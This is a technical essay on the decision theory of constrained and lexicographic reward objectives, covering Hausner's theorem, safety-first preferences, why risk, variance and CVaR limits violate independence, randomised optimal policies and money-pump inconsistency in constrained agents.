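In 1954 Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom from expected utility theory. He showed that a ranking of lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when it compares them lexicographically by the expected values of a list of utility functions. With continuity, the list needs only one function, which gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

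*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) sketches a geometric proof for a finite number of outcomes, n. Each lottery is a point in n − 1 dimensions, as in Marschak's triangle when n is 3. Whenever the agent prefers P to Q, the arrow from Q to P is an improvement. Under independence, if one arrow is an improvement, so is every arrow in the same direction, wherever it starts, and two improvements add up to another improvement. The directions of improvement therefore form a convex cone, and there is a flat surface through its tip with the whole cone on one side or on the surface itself. The direction at right angles to this surface gives the first utility function.

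Any arrows that lie on the surface join lotteries that tie on the first function. These arrows form a smaller cone, and repeating the step on that cone gives the second function. Each step removes at least one dimension, so the list has at most n − 1 functions. For lotteries over Safe, Idle and Bold under zero tolerance, the first function is the negative of cost and the second is reward.

With infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinite, as Blume and colleagues and Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, point out. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* states the theorem with a finite list in every case and applies it to histories of any finite length. There are infinitely many such histories, so the theorem needs a further condition to guarantee a finite list.

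An ordinary constrained preference violates independence, so by Hausner's theorem no list of utilities, however long, can represent it.

This may seem odd, because the constrained preference looks lexicographic, with feasibility first and reward second. Blume and colleagues remark that any preference defined by whether a constraint is met has a lexicographic representation. Their example, from the economist John Chipman, is an investor who minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth. The investor's first utility is 0 for ruin and 1 for every other outcome, so its expected value is the probability of avoiding ruin.

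Chipman's constraint applies to each outcome separately, whereas a limit on expected cost applies to the lottery as a whole. Suppose feasible lotteries score 1 and infeasible ones score 0. Bold scores 0, while Idle and the equal mixture of the two, which is feasible, both score 1. An expected utility would have to give the mixture ½. The constrained preference can be lexicographic in the loose sense of having a first and a second criterion, but independence requires the first criterion to be an average, and this one isn't.

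### A single outcome that outweighs everything else

*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, which Mehran Shakerinava, Siamak Ravanbakhsh and Adam Oberman presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, applies Hausner's approach to safety.

The paper's Safety First axiom ranks any lottery with a chance of disaster below every lottery without one. It doesn't directly compare two risky lotteries, but independence extends it to them. If one lottery carries a 1% chance of disaster and another carries 2%, independence allows the agent to remove the 1% chance they share. This leaves a safe lottery and one with a 1 in 99 chance of disaster. The agent prefers the safe one, so it must also prefer the original lottery with the 1% chance, and reward counts only when the probabilities of disaster are equal.

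The three authors assume that a preference satisfies continuity among safe lotteries and ranks some of them above others. They prove that such a preference has this form exactly when a two-part utility represents it. A safe outcome with reward r has utility (0, r), and disaster has utility (−1, 0). A lottery's utility is the average over its outcomes, so the first part is the negative of the probability of disaster and the second is the expected reward, with disaster counted as zero. For example, a lottery with a one-third chance of disaster, a one-half chance of a reward of 4 and a one-sixth chance of a reward of 6 has utility (−⅓, 3).

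In a sequential problem, each step's reward is weighted by the probability that the rest of the run is safe. A history that ends in disaster has a utility of (−1, 0), however much reward the agent collected beforehand.

In *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, Herzberg (2009) had already proved a mirror image of the single-decision result, with infinitely good outcomes in place of an infinitely bad one. Under his axiom, any chance of such an outcome is better than every lottery without it, and he gives Pascal's wager as the main historical example. He also allows several such outcomes, each infinitely better than the one before.

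### A best policy that needs no randomness

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that the policy that is best from every starting state of a lexicographic MDP can also be deterministic. In a constrained MDP, the agent may have to choose actions at random.

The proof solves an ordinary MDP for the first utility and discards every action that isn't optimal for it, so all remaining policies do equally well on that utility. It then solves another ordinary MDP for the second utility using only the remaining actions, and continues down the list.

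The theorem assumes that every utility in the list discounts the future, with a multiplier below 1 at each step. It therefore doesn't cover the paper's own safety utility, whose multiplier is exactly 1 because a disaster counts the same whenever it happens. The gap isn't serious for a task with a fixed number of steps, because one can work backwards from the last step without discounting, as long as the state includes the number of steps left.

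The paper illustrates such a task with a four-step problem in which leaving certain states carries a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting state, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because the left route is safer. From another, the two routes are equally risky, so it goes right for the reward.

### Three ways to balance risk and cost

An appendix to the paper compares a constraint, a penalty and a lexicographic objective, using the example of an agent that has to reach a target by a short path. Part of the area on the way is unsafe, and the risk is the portion of the path inside it.

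| Method | What it minimises | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Length, with risk at most δ | Through the unsafe area if δ is above zero, around it if δ is zero |
| Penalty | Length plus a price times risk | Through the unsafe area |
| Lexicographic | Risk first, then length | Around the unsafe area |

The lexicographic agent takes the safest of the three paths, and so does an agent with a zero-tolerance constraint, because a completely safe path exists. If every path crossed some of the unsafe area, the zero-tolerance constraint would have no solution, but the lexicographic agent would still take the path with the least risk.

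The path an agent takes under a penalty depends on the size of the penalty. If the agent has only a finite number of routes, a large enough penalty makes it choose the safest one. The paper concedes a version of this point in its limitations section, which says that a single reward may be enough for a particular task in a known, fixed environment. The penalty has to suit that environment, though, whereas the lexicographic objective is the same in every environment.

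### When risk can always be lower

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* warns that lexicographic objectives are suitable only where the objectives can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. This restriction is serious because a lexicographic agent gives up any amount of reward for even the smallest reduction in risk.

The lexicographic taxi considers reward only to break exact ties in risk, and an agent that estimates probabilities from data will rarely find one. If each reduction in speed makes a collision slightly less likely, and staying in the garage makes it impossible, the taxi never leaves the garage. If the taxi can inspect its brakes as often as it likes, and every inspection halves the remaining risk of failure, no number of inspections is best, because another would always reduce the risk further.

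Ties are more plausible when many policies have no risk. One suggested possible first priority is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. If thousands of policies give it no chance of leaving, they all tie, and the one with the highest reward is chosen. But a designer who can't show that the chance is exactly zero has the same problem as in the slow taxi example.

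Allowing some tolerance makes reward matter again, but it also brings back the violation of independence. The paper cites an algorithm by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib that lets each objective fall short of its best value by an acceptable amount. If the agent treats every lottery within a fixed distance of the minimum risk as safe enough, and then maximises reward, the taxi leaves the garage. But this limit is above the minimum, so some lotteries are strictly inside it and the general proof applies.

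### Limits on the probability of a bad event

Many safety requirements limit the probability of an event instead of an average cost. For example, a taxi might have to keep its chance of a collision at or below 5%. This is still an expected-cost limit, because if the cost is 1 when a collision occurs and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a collision.

The general proof therefore applies. An option with an 8% chance of a collision is infeasible, but an equal mixture of it and staying in the garage has only a 4% chance and is feasible. If the option has more reward than some feasible alternative, mixing each equally with staying in the garage reverses the preference between them.

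McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, sets out three kinds of limit on the total cost of a run:

- an expectation limit, on the average total;
- a chance limit, on the probability that the total exceeds a budget;
- an almost-sure limit, under which the total must stay within the budget with probability 1.

He writes a chance limit as an expected cost by adding the running total to the state and charging 1 at the last step if the total exceeds the budget. An almost-sure limit is a chance limit with an allowed probability of zero, so it is a zero-tolerance constraint. An agent that ranks infeasible lotteries by the probability of exceeding the budget, and then by reward, satisfies independence.

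Each kind of constraint also has an "anytime" version, which applies the limit to the running total after every step. For expectations, this means one expected-cost limit per step, and the general proof covers this case if some lottery is strictly within every limit.

These limits break the same axioms but differ in how hard it is to compute the best policy. Linear programming can find it efficiently under an expectation limit if the agent may randomise. McMahan notes that the problem is NP-hard under the other kinds of limit even when the agent may randomise, so nobody knows an efficient exact method that works in general.

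A cap on value at risk, a common measure in finance, is also a chance limit. If the 95% value at risk is 100, the loss exceeds 100 in at most 5% of cases. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) notes that ordinary quantiles have convex level sets, meaning that any mixture of two lotteries with the same quantile also has that quantile. A cap on value at risk behaves the same way under mixing as an expected-cost limit.

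### Limits on variance

Unlike a limit on expected cost, a limit on variance can make a mixture of two feasible lotteries infeasible. Suppose an agent maximises expected money while keeping the variance at or below 16. Getting 0 for certain and getting 10 for certain both have a variance of 0, so both are feasible. An equal mixture of them has a mean of 5, and both outcomes are 5 away from that mean, so its variance is 25, which is over the limit.

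The agent prefers a sure 10 to a sure 0. Mixing each equally with a sure 0 turns the first into a coin toss between 10 and 0, which is infeasible, and leaves the second unchanged, so the agent now prefers the second. The preference reverses even though all three original lotteries were feasible. The agent also turns down a chance of winning 10 when losing the toss would leave it with the same 0 it chose.

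The variance of a mixture of A and B is

p·Var(A) + (1−p)·Var(B) + p(1−p)(mean of A − mean of B)².

The last term comes from uncertainty about which lottery the agent will get. If the agent has a probability p of getting 10 and otherwise gets 0, the variance is 100p(1−p). This is at most 16 only if p is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. So the agent accepts a 20% chance of 10, rejects a 50% chance and accepts an 80% chance.

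Continuity fails too. A sure 5 ranks between a sure 10 and a sure 0, but no mixture of 10 and 0 is exactly as good as a sure 5. Feasible mixtures have a mean of at most 2 or at least 8, and infeasible mixtures rank below all the feasible ones.

Zero tolerance doesn't restore independence for a variance constraint. An agent that ranks lotteries by lowest variance first and then by mean still prefers a sure 10 to a sure 0, and still reverses this preference when we mix each with a sure 0.

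Replacing the cap with a penalty does not repair the axiom either. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximises its mean reward minus a multiple of the variance. In their example, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between receiving 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty to their fifth axiom, which concerns delay, and say that adding memory to the state solves it.

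Memory allows a reward to reproduce the best policy in that example, but the ranking itself also breaks independence. With a multiple of 3, a sure 10 scores 10 and a sure 0 scores 0, so the sure 10 ranks higher. Mixing each equally with a sure 0 reverses the order, because the first mixture scores 5 − 75 = −70 and the second scores 0.

Nakamura describes an agent that uses variance without violating independence: it prefers the higher mean and uses lower variance only to break ties. When two lotteries have the same mean, the one with the lower variance also has the lower average squared payoff. That average is an expectation, so mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery preserves their order. A cap on the average squared distance from a fixed target would likewise be an expected-cost limit. Variance can violate independence because it measures distance from the lottery's own mean,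 which changes when another lottery is mixed in.

### Limits on tail risk

Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Many people in finance prefer it to value at risk because it accounts for the size of extreme losses. A cap on it behaves like a cap on variance when options are mixed.

Suppose the average loss in the worst 10% of cases must be at most 4, and take three lotteries:

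- A has a reward of 2 and a certain loss of 4, so its average loss in the worst tenth is 4.
- B has a reward of 1 and no loss.
- C has no reward and a 1% chance of losing 40. Its worst tenth consists of that 1% and another 9% with no loss, so the average there is also 4.

All three are feasible, and the agent prefers A to B because of its reward. Mixing A and B each equally with C reverses that preference. The mixture of A and C has a 0.5% chance of losing 40 and a 50% chance of losing 4. Its worst tenth therefore contains 0.5% at 40 and 9.5% at 4, which averages 5.8 and makes the mixture infeasible. The mixture of B and C has a 0.5% chance of losing 40 and otherwise loses nothing, so its worst tenth averages 2 and it remains feasible.

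This example fits a general result proved in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (2019): the expected shortfall of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of its parts' expected shortfalls. Here the weighted average is 4 and the mixture's expected shortfall is 5.8. *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* (2021) notes that expected shortfall lacks convex level sets.

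The result is consistent with expected shortfall rewarding diversification, because diversifying is different from mixing lotteries. An investor who diversifies holds half of each asset, so a large loss on one may coincide with a small loss on the other. Expected shortfall then can't exceed the weighted average of the two assets' expected shortfalls. If the investor instead tosses a coin to choose one asset, which mixes the lotteries, expected shortfall can't fall below that average.

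Few risk measures avoid this problem. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (2014) describes a theorem that Stefan Weber proved in 2006 about monetary risk measures, which express risk as an amount of capital. Suppose that mixing two acceptable positions always gives an acceptable one, and that mixing two unacceptable positions always gives an unacceptable one. Then, under some further conditions, the measure is a shortfall risk measure, which is different from expected shortfall. A cap on a shortfall risk measure limits the expected value of some function of the loss, so it is another expected-cost limit.

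### Which axioms each limit breaks

The table covers cases where feasible lotteries differ in reward. In every row except the second, some infeasible lottery has more reward than some feasible one. "Above the minimum" means some lottery is strictly inside the limit. An agent that leaves infeasible lotteries unranked also breaks completeness.

| Limit | Ranking of infeasible lotteries | Independence | Continuity |
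|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, above the minimum | Any | Fails | Fails |
| Expected cost, with reward falling in a straight line as cost rises | By reward | Holds | Holds |
| Expected cost, zero tolerance | By cost, then reward | Holds | Fails |
| Expected cost, zero tolerance | All tied | Fails | Fails |
| Probability of a bad event or value at risk, above the minimum | Any | Fails | Fails |
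| Budget that every run must meet | By probability of exceeding it, then reward | Holds | Fails |
| Variance, as in the example | Any | Fails, even among feasible lotteries | Fails |
| Conditional value at risk, as in the example | Any | Fails, even among feasible lotteries | Fails |

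## Why does a constrained agent prefer a random mixture to each of its parts?

An agent that maximises expected utility gains nothing by tossing a coin between two options, because the toss is worth the average of the two. A constrained agent often does gain, because the toss lets it sometimes use an option that would exceed the limit on its own, while staying within the limit on average.

### Betweenness

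If an agent satisfies the independence axiom and weakly prefers A to B, applying the axiom twice shows that the mixture pA + (1−p)B ranks no higher than A and no lower than B.

- Mix A and B each with A, giving A the extra weight p. The results are A itself and pA + (1−p)B, so the agent weakly prefers A to the mixture.
- Mix A and B each with B, giving B the extra weight 1−p. The results are pA + (1−p)B and B itself, so the agent weakly prefers the mixture to B.

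The mixture therefore ranks somewhere from B up to A, and it can't be strictly better than both. Decision theorists call this property betweenness.

Suppose the taxi is limited to an average of one stop a day. Safe gives a reward of 1 with no stops, while Bold gives a reward of 3 with two stops, which exceeds the limit. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an expected reward of 2 with one stop on average, which is within the limit. The agent therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to either option, which violates the independence axiom.

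Betweenness is a weaker condition than independence. It requires indifference curves in Marschak's triangle to be straight, but they needn't be parallel. Some agents who violate independence still satisfy betweenness, but the constrained preference violates both.

A coin toss between two feasible options never beats the better one, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. The gain always comes from mixing a feasible option with an infeasible one.

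### Why the best feasible policy is usually random

A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state alone. We can plot each one as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. Adding randomised policies fills in the polygon around these points, and every corner of the polygon is a deterministic policy.

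The limit is a vertical line through this polygon. If the policy with the highest reward is feasible, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the best feasible policy must lie on the line, because the agent could improve any policy strictly within the limit by mixing in a small chance of the highest-reward policy. The best feasible point is therefore where the line cuts the upper edge of the polygon. That edge usually runs from a feasible corner to an infeasible one, so the point is a mixture of the policies at those corners. A deterministic policy does equally well only if it lies on the edge exactly at the limit.

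Edge, at (3, 1), is such a coincidence when the limit is 1. If we lower the limit to 0.5, the taxi's best choice from all five options is an equal mixture of Safe and Edge, which gives (2, 0.5). For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, the taxi has to mix those two to do its best.

The gain from randomising can shrink in longer tasks, which offer more deterministic plans near the limit. Suppose the taxi has only Safe and Bold. For a single day, the best feasible deterministic plan earns 1 and the best mixture earns 2. If the limit is two stops over two days, the taxi can do as well without randomising by using Safe on one day and Bold on the other. Over three days with a limit of three stops, a deterministic plan can include only one day of Bold, so the best one earns 5, while the best mixture earns 6.

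### More limits need larger mixtures

Suppose the taxi can stay idle for no reward or take one of two routes, each with a reward of 1. One route causes two emergency stops and the other causes two speeding fines. If the taxi may average at most half a stop and half a fine, its best policy must mix all three options, taking each route a quarter of the time and staying idle for the other half.

In general, an agent with K limits needs to mix at most K + 1 deterministic policies. The policies form a many-dimensional version of the polygon, and each limit cuts it along a flat surface. A best point always lies at a corner of the remaining shape, and each such corner lies on a face of the original shape with at most K dimensions. Any point on that face is a weighted average of at most K + 1 of the face's corners, just as any point in a triangle is a weighted average of its three corners.

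Frederick Beutler and Keith Ross proved the case of one limit in 1985, for long-run averages of reward and cost. Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz proved the general result for discounted totals in 1996. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum restate it in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* and add that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, the policies in the mixture can be ordered so that neighbours differ in only one state. With one limit, the agent therefore needs at most two policies, which differ in only one state. The result assumes a fixed starting distribution, the same discount factor for every reward, and at least one feasible policy.

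The agent can toss a coin once at the start and follow one policy throughout, or toss a coin each time it reaches the state where the policies differ. Both methods work, but they need different coin probabilities. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gives a formula for converting one probability into the other, and Denardo and colleagues simplify that formula.

For example, suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at every step, staying where it is on heads and leaving for good on tails, and each step counts half as much as the one before. Its expected discounted number of decisions is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3, with staying and leaving accounting for 2/3 each. An agent that always stays makes a discounted total of 2 decisions, and an agent that leaves at once makes 1. To match the fair coin's expected totals for staying and leaving, an agent that randomizes only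 once, at the start, must choose "always stay" with probability 1/3 and "leave at once" with probability 2/3.

The two methods produce different lotteries over histories, since only the repeated toss can lead the agent to stay three times and then leave. But their expected totals are equal for every reward and cost function, so a constrained agent is indifferent between them.

### An agent that should randomise two-thirds of the way

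The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses its example of a left and a right state to show how much randomising can help. As before, moving right gives an r₀ of 1 and an r₁ of −1, staying on the left gives 0 for both, and starting on the right gives 1 for both.

Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability that the agent stays there. The expected rewards are

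V(r₀) = β(1−p) + (1−β)

V(r₁) = −β(1−p) + (1−β).

The constraint V(r₁) ≥ 0 rearranges to p ≥ (2β−1)/β. Since V(r₀) falls as p rises, the agent should choose the smallest p that the constraint allows.

If β is 0.75, that value is 2/3, so the agent stays on the left with probability 2/3 and its expected r₀ is 0.5. The agent has only two deterministic policies. Always moving gives an expected r₀ of 1 but is infeasible because its expected r₁ is −0.5. Always staying is feasible but gives an expected r₀ of 0.25, so randomising doubles the expected r₀ that the agent can achieve.

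The answer changes with the starting distribution:

| Probability of starting left (β) | Best probability of staying there | Reward when randomising | Reward of best feasible deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 8/9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For every β strictly between 0.5 and 1, the randomised policy earns 2(1−β) and the best feasible deterministic policy earns 1−β. The loss from giving up randomness is largest when β is just above 0.5, where the only feasible deterministic policy is to stay. Staying earns less than any other policy, while the best randomised policy earns almost as much as always moving. Szepesvári concludes that requiring a deterministic policy can reduce earnings by as much as the whole difference between the best and the worst policy.

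An agent in the left state can't work out what to do from that state alone, because the correct probability depends on how likely it was to start somewhere else.

### Ruling out randomness

Someone might still want a deterministic policy. Szepesvári points out that it is hard to defend a website that treats customers differently at random, or a self-driving car that makes randomised decisions. A controlled random number generator makes the decisions reproducible, but it doesn't make them easier to explain or settle who is accountable for them.

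Banning randomness also makes the problem harder to solve. Linear programming no longer works, and even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard.

The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard hard problem of deciding whether a route through a network can visit every point once and return to the start. Each point becomes a state, each connection becomes an action, and the agent gets a reward of 1 every time it leaves the starting point. With a discount factor γ of ½, a route that first returns after m steps earns a total of 1/(1−γᵐ). In a network of N points, two constraints, a minimum and a maximum, can require the total to be exactly 1/(1−γᴺ). A deterministic policy meets both only if it first returns after exactly N steps. It can't repeat a point on the way, since it would then loop and never return, so it must have visited every point once. Checking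 whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints therefore determines whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. Randomised policies avoid the difficulty because they can reach the required total by averaging shorter and longer routes.

### What a multiplier can and cannot do

A common way to solve constrained problems is to replace the limit on cost with a penalty and maximise u − λc, where the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. In the polygon of policies, the right multiplier is the slope of the upper edge where the limit cuts it, because that slope is the extra reward available per unit of extra cost.

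For Safe and Bold, the slope is (3 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 1. At this penalty rate, both options and every mixture of them score 1. The best feasible mixture maximises the score, but so do Safe, which earns only half the available reward, and Bold, which violates the constraint.

The same thing happens in the example with the left and right states. If we give r₁ a weight of 1 and add it to r₀, the terms in p cancel and every policy scores 2(1−β), or 0.5 when β is 0.75. This is the reward of the best feasible policy, so the multiplier gives the correct value for the constrained problem, but it doesn't determine which policy achieves that value. The agent always moves if the weight is below 1 and always stays if it is above 1. No weight makes staying exactly two-thirds of the time the only optimal policy.

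A better choice of score wouldn't help. Any expected score satisfies independence, which implies betweenness, so a mixture can't score higher than both of its parts. If a mixture has the highest possible score, its parts must have that score too.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob plays each move a third of the time, then every strategy, including always playing rock, wins the same amount on average. She should still play each move a third of the time, because Bob could exploit anything else by changing his strategy. The multiplier corresponds to Bob's strategy. If it could change in response to the policy, it would rise whenever the policy exceeded the limit and fall whenever the policy was below it. The right mixture is the policy that still does as well when the multiplier can change in this way.

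Some learning algorithms use this idea by adjusting the policy and the constraint's Lagrange multiplier together. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the best policy takes each action half the time. When the policy adjusted much faster than the multiplier, it kept swinging between the two deterministic policies. When the multiplier adjusted faster, the policy settled at one-half, though slowly and with some oscillation. He says that nearly all the papers he knew of that adjusted the two at different speeds made the policy the faster one, and that he hadn't seen a complete analysis of the reverse.

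### Why no fixed price works everywhere

The slope of the upper edge, and therefore the right multiplier, depends on which policies are available in the environment. Suppose the taxi works in three towns, and in each it has two options and a limit of one stop a day.

| Town | Cautious driving | Fast driving | Best feasible policy | Prices at which that policy has the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
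| Ordinary | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | Equal mixture | Exactly 1 |
| Busy | (1, 0) | (5, 2) | Equal mixture | Exactly 2 |
| Quiet | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1) | Always fast | Between 0 and 0.5 |

A taxi with a price of 1 would drive fast all day in the busy town and make two stops. In the quiet town it would drive cautiously, even though driving fast there earns more and stays within the limit. A price of 2 would suit the busy town but make the taxi too cautious in the other two. The constrained preference handles all three towns with the same reward, cost and limit.

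The earlier charger example, in which no single price could reproduce both of the agent's choices, is a case of this. To the agent, a charger that fails half the time is a different environment.

Even in a single known environment, the right penalty on cost may leave the agent indifferent between the policy the designer wants and one that exceeds the cost limit. A lexicographic objective avoids this because it always has a deterministic best policy, but it allows no positive tolerance for cost.

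### Ranking every policy with one reward

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that most constrained tasks cannot be expressed as a single reward, even within a single environment. This holds for any way of combining reward and cost, not just a fixed penalty per unit of cost.

Here, a task is a ranking of all the policies that choose actions, possibly at random, from the current state alone. A Markovian reward, which depends only on the current step, expresses the task if its expected discounted total ranks the policies in the same order. The states, actions, starting distribution and discount factor stay the same.

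Their main theorem concerns rankings that depend only on the expected totals of several rewards. If some single reward expresses such a ranking, then a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards expresses it too. The proof relies on expected totals being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Policies that tie on all the original rewards must also tie on the single reward, and a linear function with this property can only be a weighted sum of the originals. They compare the theorem to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives a group's utility as a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

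The constrained task they consider ranks feasible policies by reward and infeasible ones by how close they come to the threshold. They find that no single reward expresses it except in three cases:

- the constrained quantity and the reward rank all policies the same way;
- every policy is feasible;
- no policy has more of the constrained quantity than the threshold requires.

The last exception is slightly too broad, because it includes zero-tolerance constraints. Suppose the limit is zero stops. Bold and Breach both make two stops, so they rank equally, and a weighted sum can match this only by giving passengers no weight. But Safe also ranks above Idle, which requires giving passengers some weight. The exception is correct if no policy reaches the threshold.

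Skalse and Abate also prove that, with a few degenerate exceptions, no single Markovian reward can express a lexicographic ranking, a ranking by whichever reward is lowest, or a ranking by how many thresholds a policy meets. But a task that no such reward can express doesn't necessarily violate independence. A lexicographic ranking violates only continuity, whereas ranking by the lowest reward violates betweenness. For example, a policy with rewards (1, 0) and one with (0, 1) both score 0, but an equal mixture of them scores ½.

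Requiring a reward to match the whole ranking of policies is demanding. Skalse and Abate defend the requirement by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly. If the designer only needs one particular deterministic policy to be optimal, a reward of 0 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other action always works.

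Constrained tasks whose best policy is random still fail this easier test. Skalse and Abate show that no Markovian reward makes a randomised policy the only optimal one. A reward that depends on the whole history can't do so either because, as Denardo and colleagues note, every policy is a mixture of policies that never randomise. If a randomised policy is optimal, then by betweenness at least one of the policies in its mixture must be optimal too.

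### Separating good policies from bad ones

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) studies a different question, which does not involve maximisation. It defines a task as a finite list of acceptable policies and a finite list of unacceptable ones, for one environment with a fixed starting state. A set of rewards with minimum thresholds expresses the task if every acceptable policy meets all the thresholds and every unacceptable one misses at least one.

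Suppose an agent has two actions in each of two states, and the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. Any single reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal. Miura instead uses two constraints on how often the agent takes the second action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted count is 0 for a policy that never takes this action and 10 for one that always takes it. Requiring the count to be at least 2 and at most 8 rules out these two policies and keeps the two acceptable ones.

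Miura proves that some set of thresholds admits every acceptable policy and excludes every unacceptable one if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same action frequencies as a mixture of acceptable ones. This condition is necessary because a mixture of feasible policies is always feasible. When it holds, the designer needs at most one reward per unacceptable policy, since each threshold can exclude one of them. If all the listed policies are deterministic, it is enough that no acceptable policy has the same frequencies as an unacceptable one.

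A single reward with one threshold can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same frequencies as a mixture of unacceptable ones. Constraints can therefore express tasks that one reward can't. Miura remarks that these tasks can be thought of as violating the independence axiom, but doesn't prove it. The results also don't cover how a constrained agent ranks the feasible policies.

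### Averaging before or after applying the limit

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of writing down an objective. It treats an objective as a ranking of policies that depend only on the current state, as Skalse and Abate do. One way of writing objectives can express another if it can produce every ranking the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions.

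It matters whether a formula transforms rewards before or after averaging. A designer can apply any function to each history's total reward and then average the results. Subramani and colleagues prove that this method can express exactly the same rankings as assigning an arbitrary number to each whole history. The result is always an expected utility, so it satisfies independence.

Applying a function after averaging can produce rankings that no utility function over histories can. For example, an agent may want a certain history to occur with a probability of at least ½ and not care how far the probability exceeds ½. A utility function that favours this history must assign it a higher number than the alternatives. The agent would then prefer a probability of 0.9 to one of 0.5, although the designer wanted it to be indifferent between them.

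A constrained objective also applies its limit after averaging. The taxi's ranking can be written as a single score. A feasible lottery scores its expected reward, and an infeasible one scores minus the amount by which it exceeds the limit. Since the taxi's rewards are never negative, every feasible lottery ranks above every infeasible one. Safe scores 1, Bold scores −1 and their equal mixture scores 2, but an expected utility would have to give the mixture the average of its parts, which is 0. So a single number can represent the constrained preference, but it can't be an average over histories. Subramani and colleagues point out that some lexicographic rankings, by contrast, can't be represented by any real-valued score for policies.

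The negative results in this comparison still hold for policies that can remember the past, but some of the positive results don't. The more expressive methods may also be impractical. To match every ranking that a numerical score over action frequencies can give, a function of several expected rewards may need a separate reward for every possible transition between states. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of the 17 methods are too hard to optimise in general.

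## Does a constrained agent keep to its plan as uncertainty is resolved?

A constrained agent can make a plan, learn something the plan already allowed for, and then prefer to do something else. This happens if it reapplies its limit after each piece of news, because a plan that meets the limit on average may exceed it once a particular outcome is known. Such an agent can pay to change its plan and then pay again to change it back.

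### Before and after the toss

Suppose a fair coin, tossed each morning, replaces the taxi's unreliable charger. On tails the taxi gets Idle, and on heads the agent chooses between Safe, (1, 0), and Bold, (3, 2). The limit is still an average of one stop a day.

Before the toss, the agent plans to take Bold on heads, because (1.5, 1) is feasible and beats the (0.5, 0) it would get by planning Safe. If the coin lands heads and the agent then applies the limit of 1 to the rest of the day, Bold is infeasible and it takes Safe. It departs from its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened, since the plan already specified what to do on heads.

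An overall limit applies once, to the whole plan, before the agent learns anything, while a conditional limit applies again after each piece of news, to what remains of the plan. Bold on heads meets an overall limit of 1 but not a conditional limit of 1.

The conflict follows from the failure of independence. If an agent carries out its plans, and its choice after heads ignores what would have happened after tails, it must rank the two mixtures in the same order as it ranks Safe and Bold. A constrained agent doesn't, so it must either sometimes depart from its plans or let its choice after heads depend on what would have happened after tails.

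Lotito reports in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that Howard Raiffa made this argument about Allais's choices in 1968. Allais's two questions both give an 11% chance of reaching the same choice between a sure sum and a gamble. Most people in effect plan to take the sure sum in one question and the gamble in the other. Someone who reaches the choice and ignores what could have happened in the other 89% of cases will pick the same option both times, and so abandon one of the plans.

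### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

The taxi can lose reward by changing its plan. Suppose it starts with the plan "Safe on heads", and each change of plan reduces its reward by 0.1, the equivalent of one passenger.

1. Before the toss, someone offers to change the plan to "Bold on heads". After the fee, the new plan gives (1.4, 1), which is feasible and better than (0.5, 0), so the agent pays.
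2. If the coin lands tails, the taxi stays in the garage, and the agent has lost 0.1.
3. If the coin lands heads, the agent applies the limit afresh. Bold now gives (2.9, 2), which is infeasible. Someone offers to change back to Safe for another 0.1, which gives (0.8, 0), and the agent pays again.

| Coin | Reward without trading | Reward after trading |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tails | 0 | −0.1 |

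The agent is worse off on both branches, and its cost is zero either way. Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump. If the taxi makes these trades every morning, it loses an average of 1.5 passengers a day.

The first fee could be any amount below 1, because the new plan adds 1 to expected reward. The second could be any size, because after heads the agent would give up a thousand passengers to get back within the limit.

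The example assumes that the agent can choose only Safe or Bold on heads. If it could also toss a second coin to decide between them, it would do so after heads, because the second toss gives (2, 1), which just meets the limit. But before the first toss, it would still prefer a plan of Bold on heads, which gives (1.5, 1), to a plan of a second toss on heads, which gives (1, 0.5). The same trades therefore work with the second toss in place of Safe.

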